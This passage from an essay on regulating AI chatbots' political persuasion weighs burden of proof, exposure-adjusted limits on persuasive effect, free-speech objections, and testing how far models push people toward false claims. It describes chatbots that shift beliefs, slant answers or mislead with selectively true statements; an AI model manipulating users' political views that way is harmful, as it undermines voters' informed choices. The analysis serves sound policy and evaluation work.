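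People who expect serious harm can point out that wrongly releasing a model is harder to undo than wrongly delaying it. A company can release a delayed model later, but countries seldom rerun elections. If a chatbot also makes people less trusting of one another, rebuilding that trust could take decades. This is a strong argument for short delays when a model is new and an election is near, but a much weaker one for permanent restrictions, because the losses they cause keep growing.

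Sceptics can reply that small effects change who wins only in very close races, and that restricting a careful company's chatbot may send its users to a worse one. The restriction would then deprive people of a useful service and prevent very little persuasion. These objections are weaker if one company supplies most of the market, or if a shift affects hundreds of contests at once.

### Who has to prove what

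For other risks, the leading companies accept much of the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google DeepMind says it also applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level. It initially could not rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and CBRN weapons, although further analysis showed that the model had not reached that level.

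The same rule would be difficult to apply to persuasion. An evaluator can sometimes rule out that a model could help build a biological weapon by showing that it fails at a necessary step. Evaluators can't do this for persuasion, because ordinary chatbots have already changed people's minds. No widely used chatbot, newspaper or search engine could pass a test that required ruling out any population-level effect.

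The rule becomes workable if it sets a definite limit and accounts for exposure. With a limit of 0.5 points and 2% of voters exposed, the developer has to rule out a lasting effect above 25 points on those voters. That should be easy for most issues, since *Levers* estimated an immediate effect of 15.9 points even for a hypothetical chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible. With 50% exposed, the developer has to rule out anything above 1 point. Existing evidence suggests that an openly persuasive chatbot would fail, so the developer would have to show that its chatbot's answers don't favour one side.

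Developers should carry the burden of proof because they have the evidence. Only they know how many people discuss an election with their chatbot, and outsiders can't prove a risk using data they can't see. The burden would also grow with reach, so a small company or a university project would have little to prove.

A serious free-speech objection is that democracies normally require the person who wants to restrict political speech to justify it, and don't ask authors to prove that their books won't change votes. The objection is strongest against withholding a model and against rules on what a user may ask it to write. It is weaker against a duty to publish figures on exposure and slant, because nobody outside the company can read millions of private conversations the way anyone can read a newspaper to see which party it supports.

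As with the smallest effect that matters, the developer should not choose the limit alone. A public authority could set the limit, and the developer would then have to show that its model stays within it.

### Persuasion that leaves people better informed

A limit on persuasiveness could also block accurate and useful information. The chatbot that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested moved belief in conspiracy theories by more than 10 points in either direction, so a 10-point limit would have banned it from debunking the theories as well as from promoting them. The limit would also rule out a chatbot that persuaded people to get vaccinated, or one that explained a ballot measure so clearly that they changed their minds.

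Weakening a model's arguments in general is a bad safeguard, because chatbots persuade partly by supplying facts. A developer could pass a simple persuasiveness test by making its model less informative.

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by testing how far a model moves people towards claims that are known to be false. With a limit of 5 points, the original conspiracy chatbot would have failed, and the version restricted to accurate arguments, which kept most of the original's ability to correct people, would have passed. The test is also practical because it needs hundreds of participants rather than hundreds of thousands.

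This doesn't settle every case. Most political disputes are partly about values, and neither side of an argument about basic income is simply false. A chatbot can also mislead with true statements by leaving out those that support the other side. People who distrust whoever decides what is false will also distrust the test. Evaluators could reduce that distrust by using only claims on which the evidence is overwhelming, such as the date of an election, but the test would then cover a narrower range of lies.

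For disputed questions, the test is whether the chatbot treats both sides alike. A chatbot that argues for and against basic income with equal care, for anyone who asks, may change many people's minds without pushing the population in a direction its developer chose. Average opinion may still shift, because one side may have better arguments. A rule that treated every such shift as harm would require chatbots to protect existing opinions, including mistaken ones. The exposure calculation should therefore count only the share of answers that are slanted or misleading.
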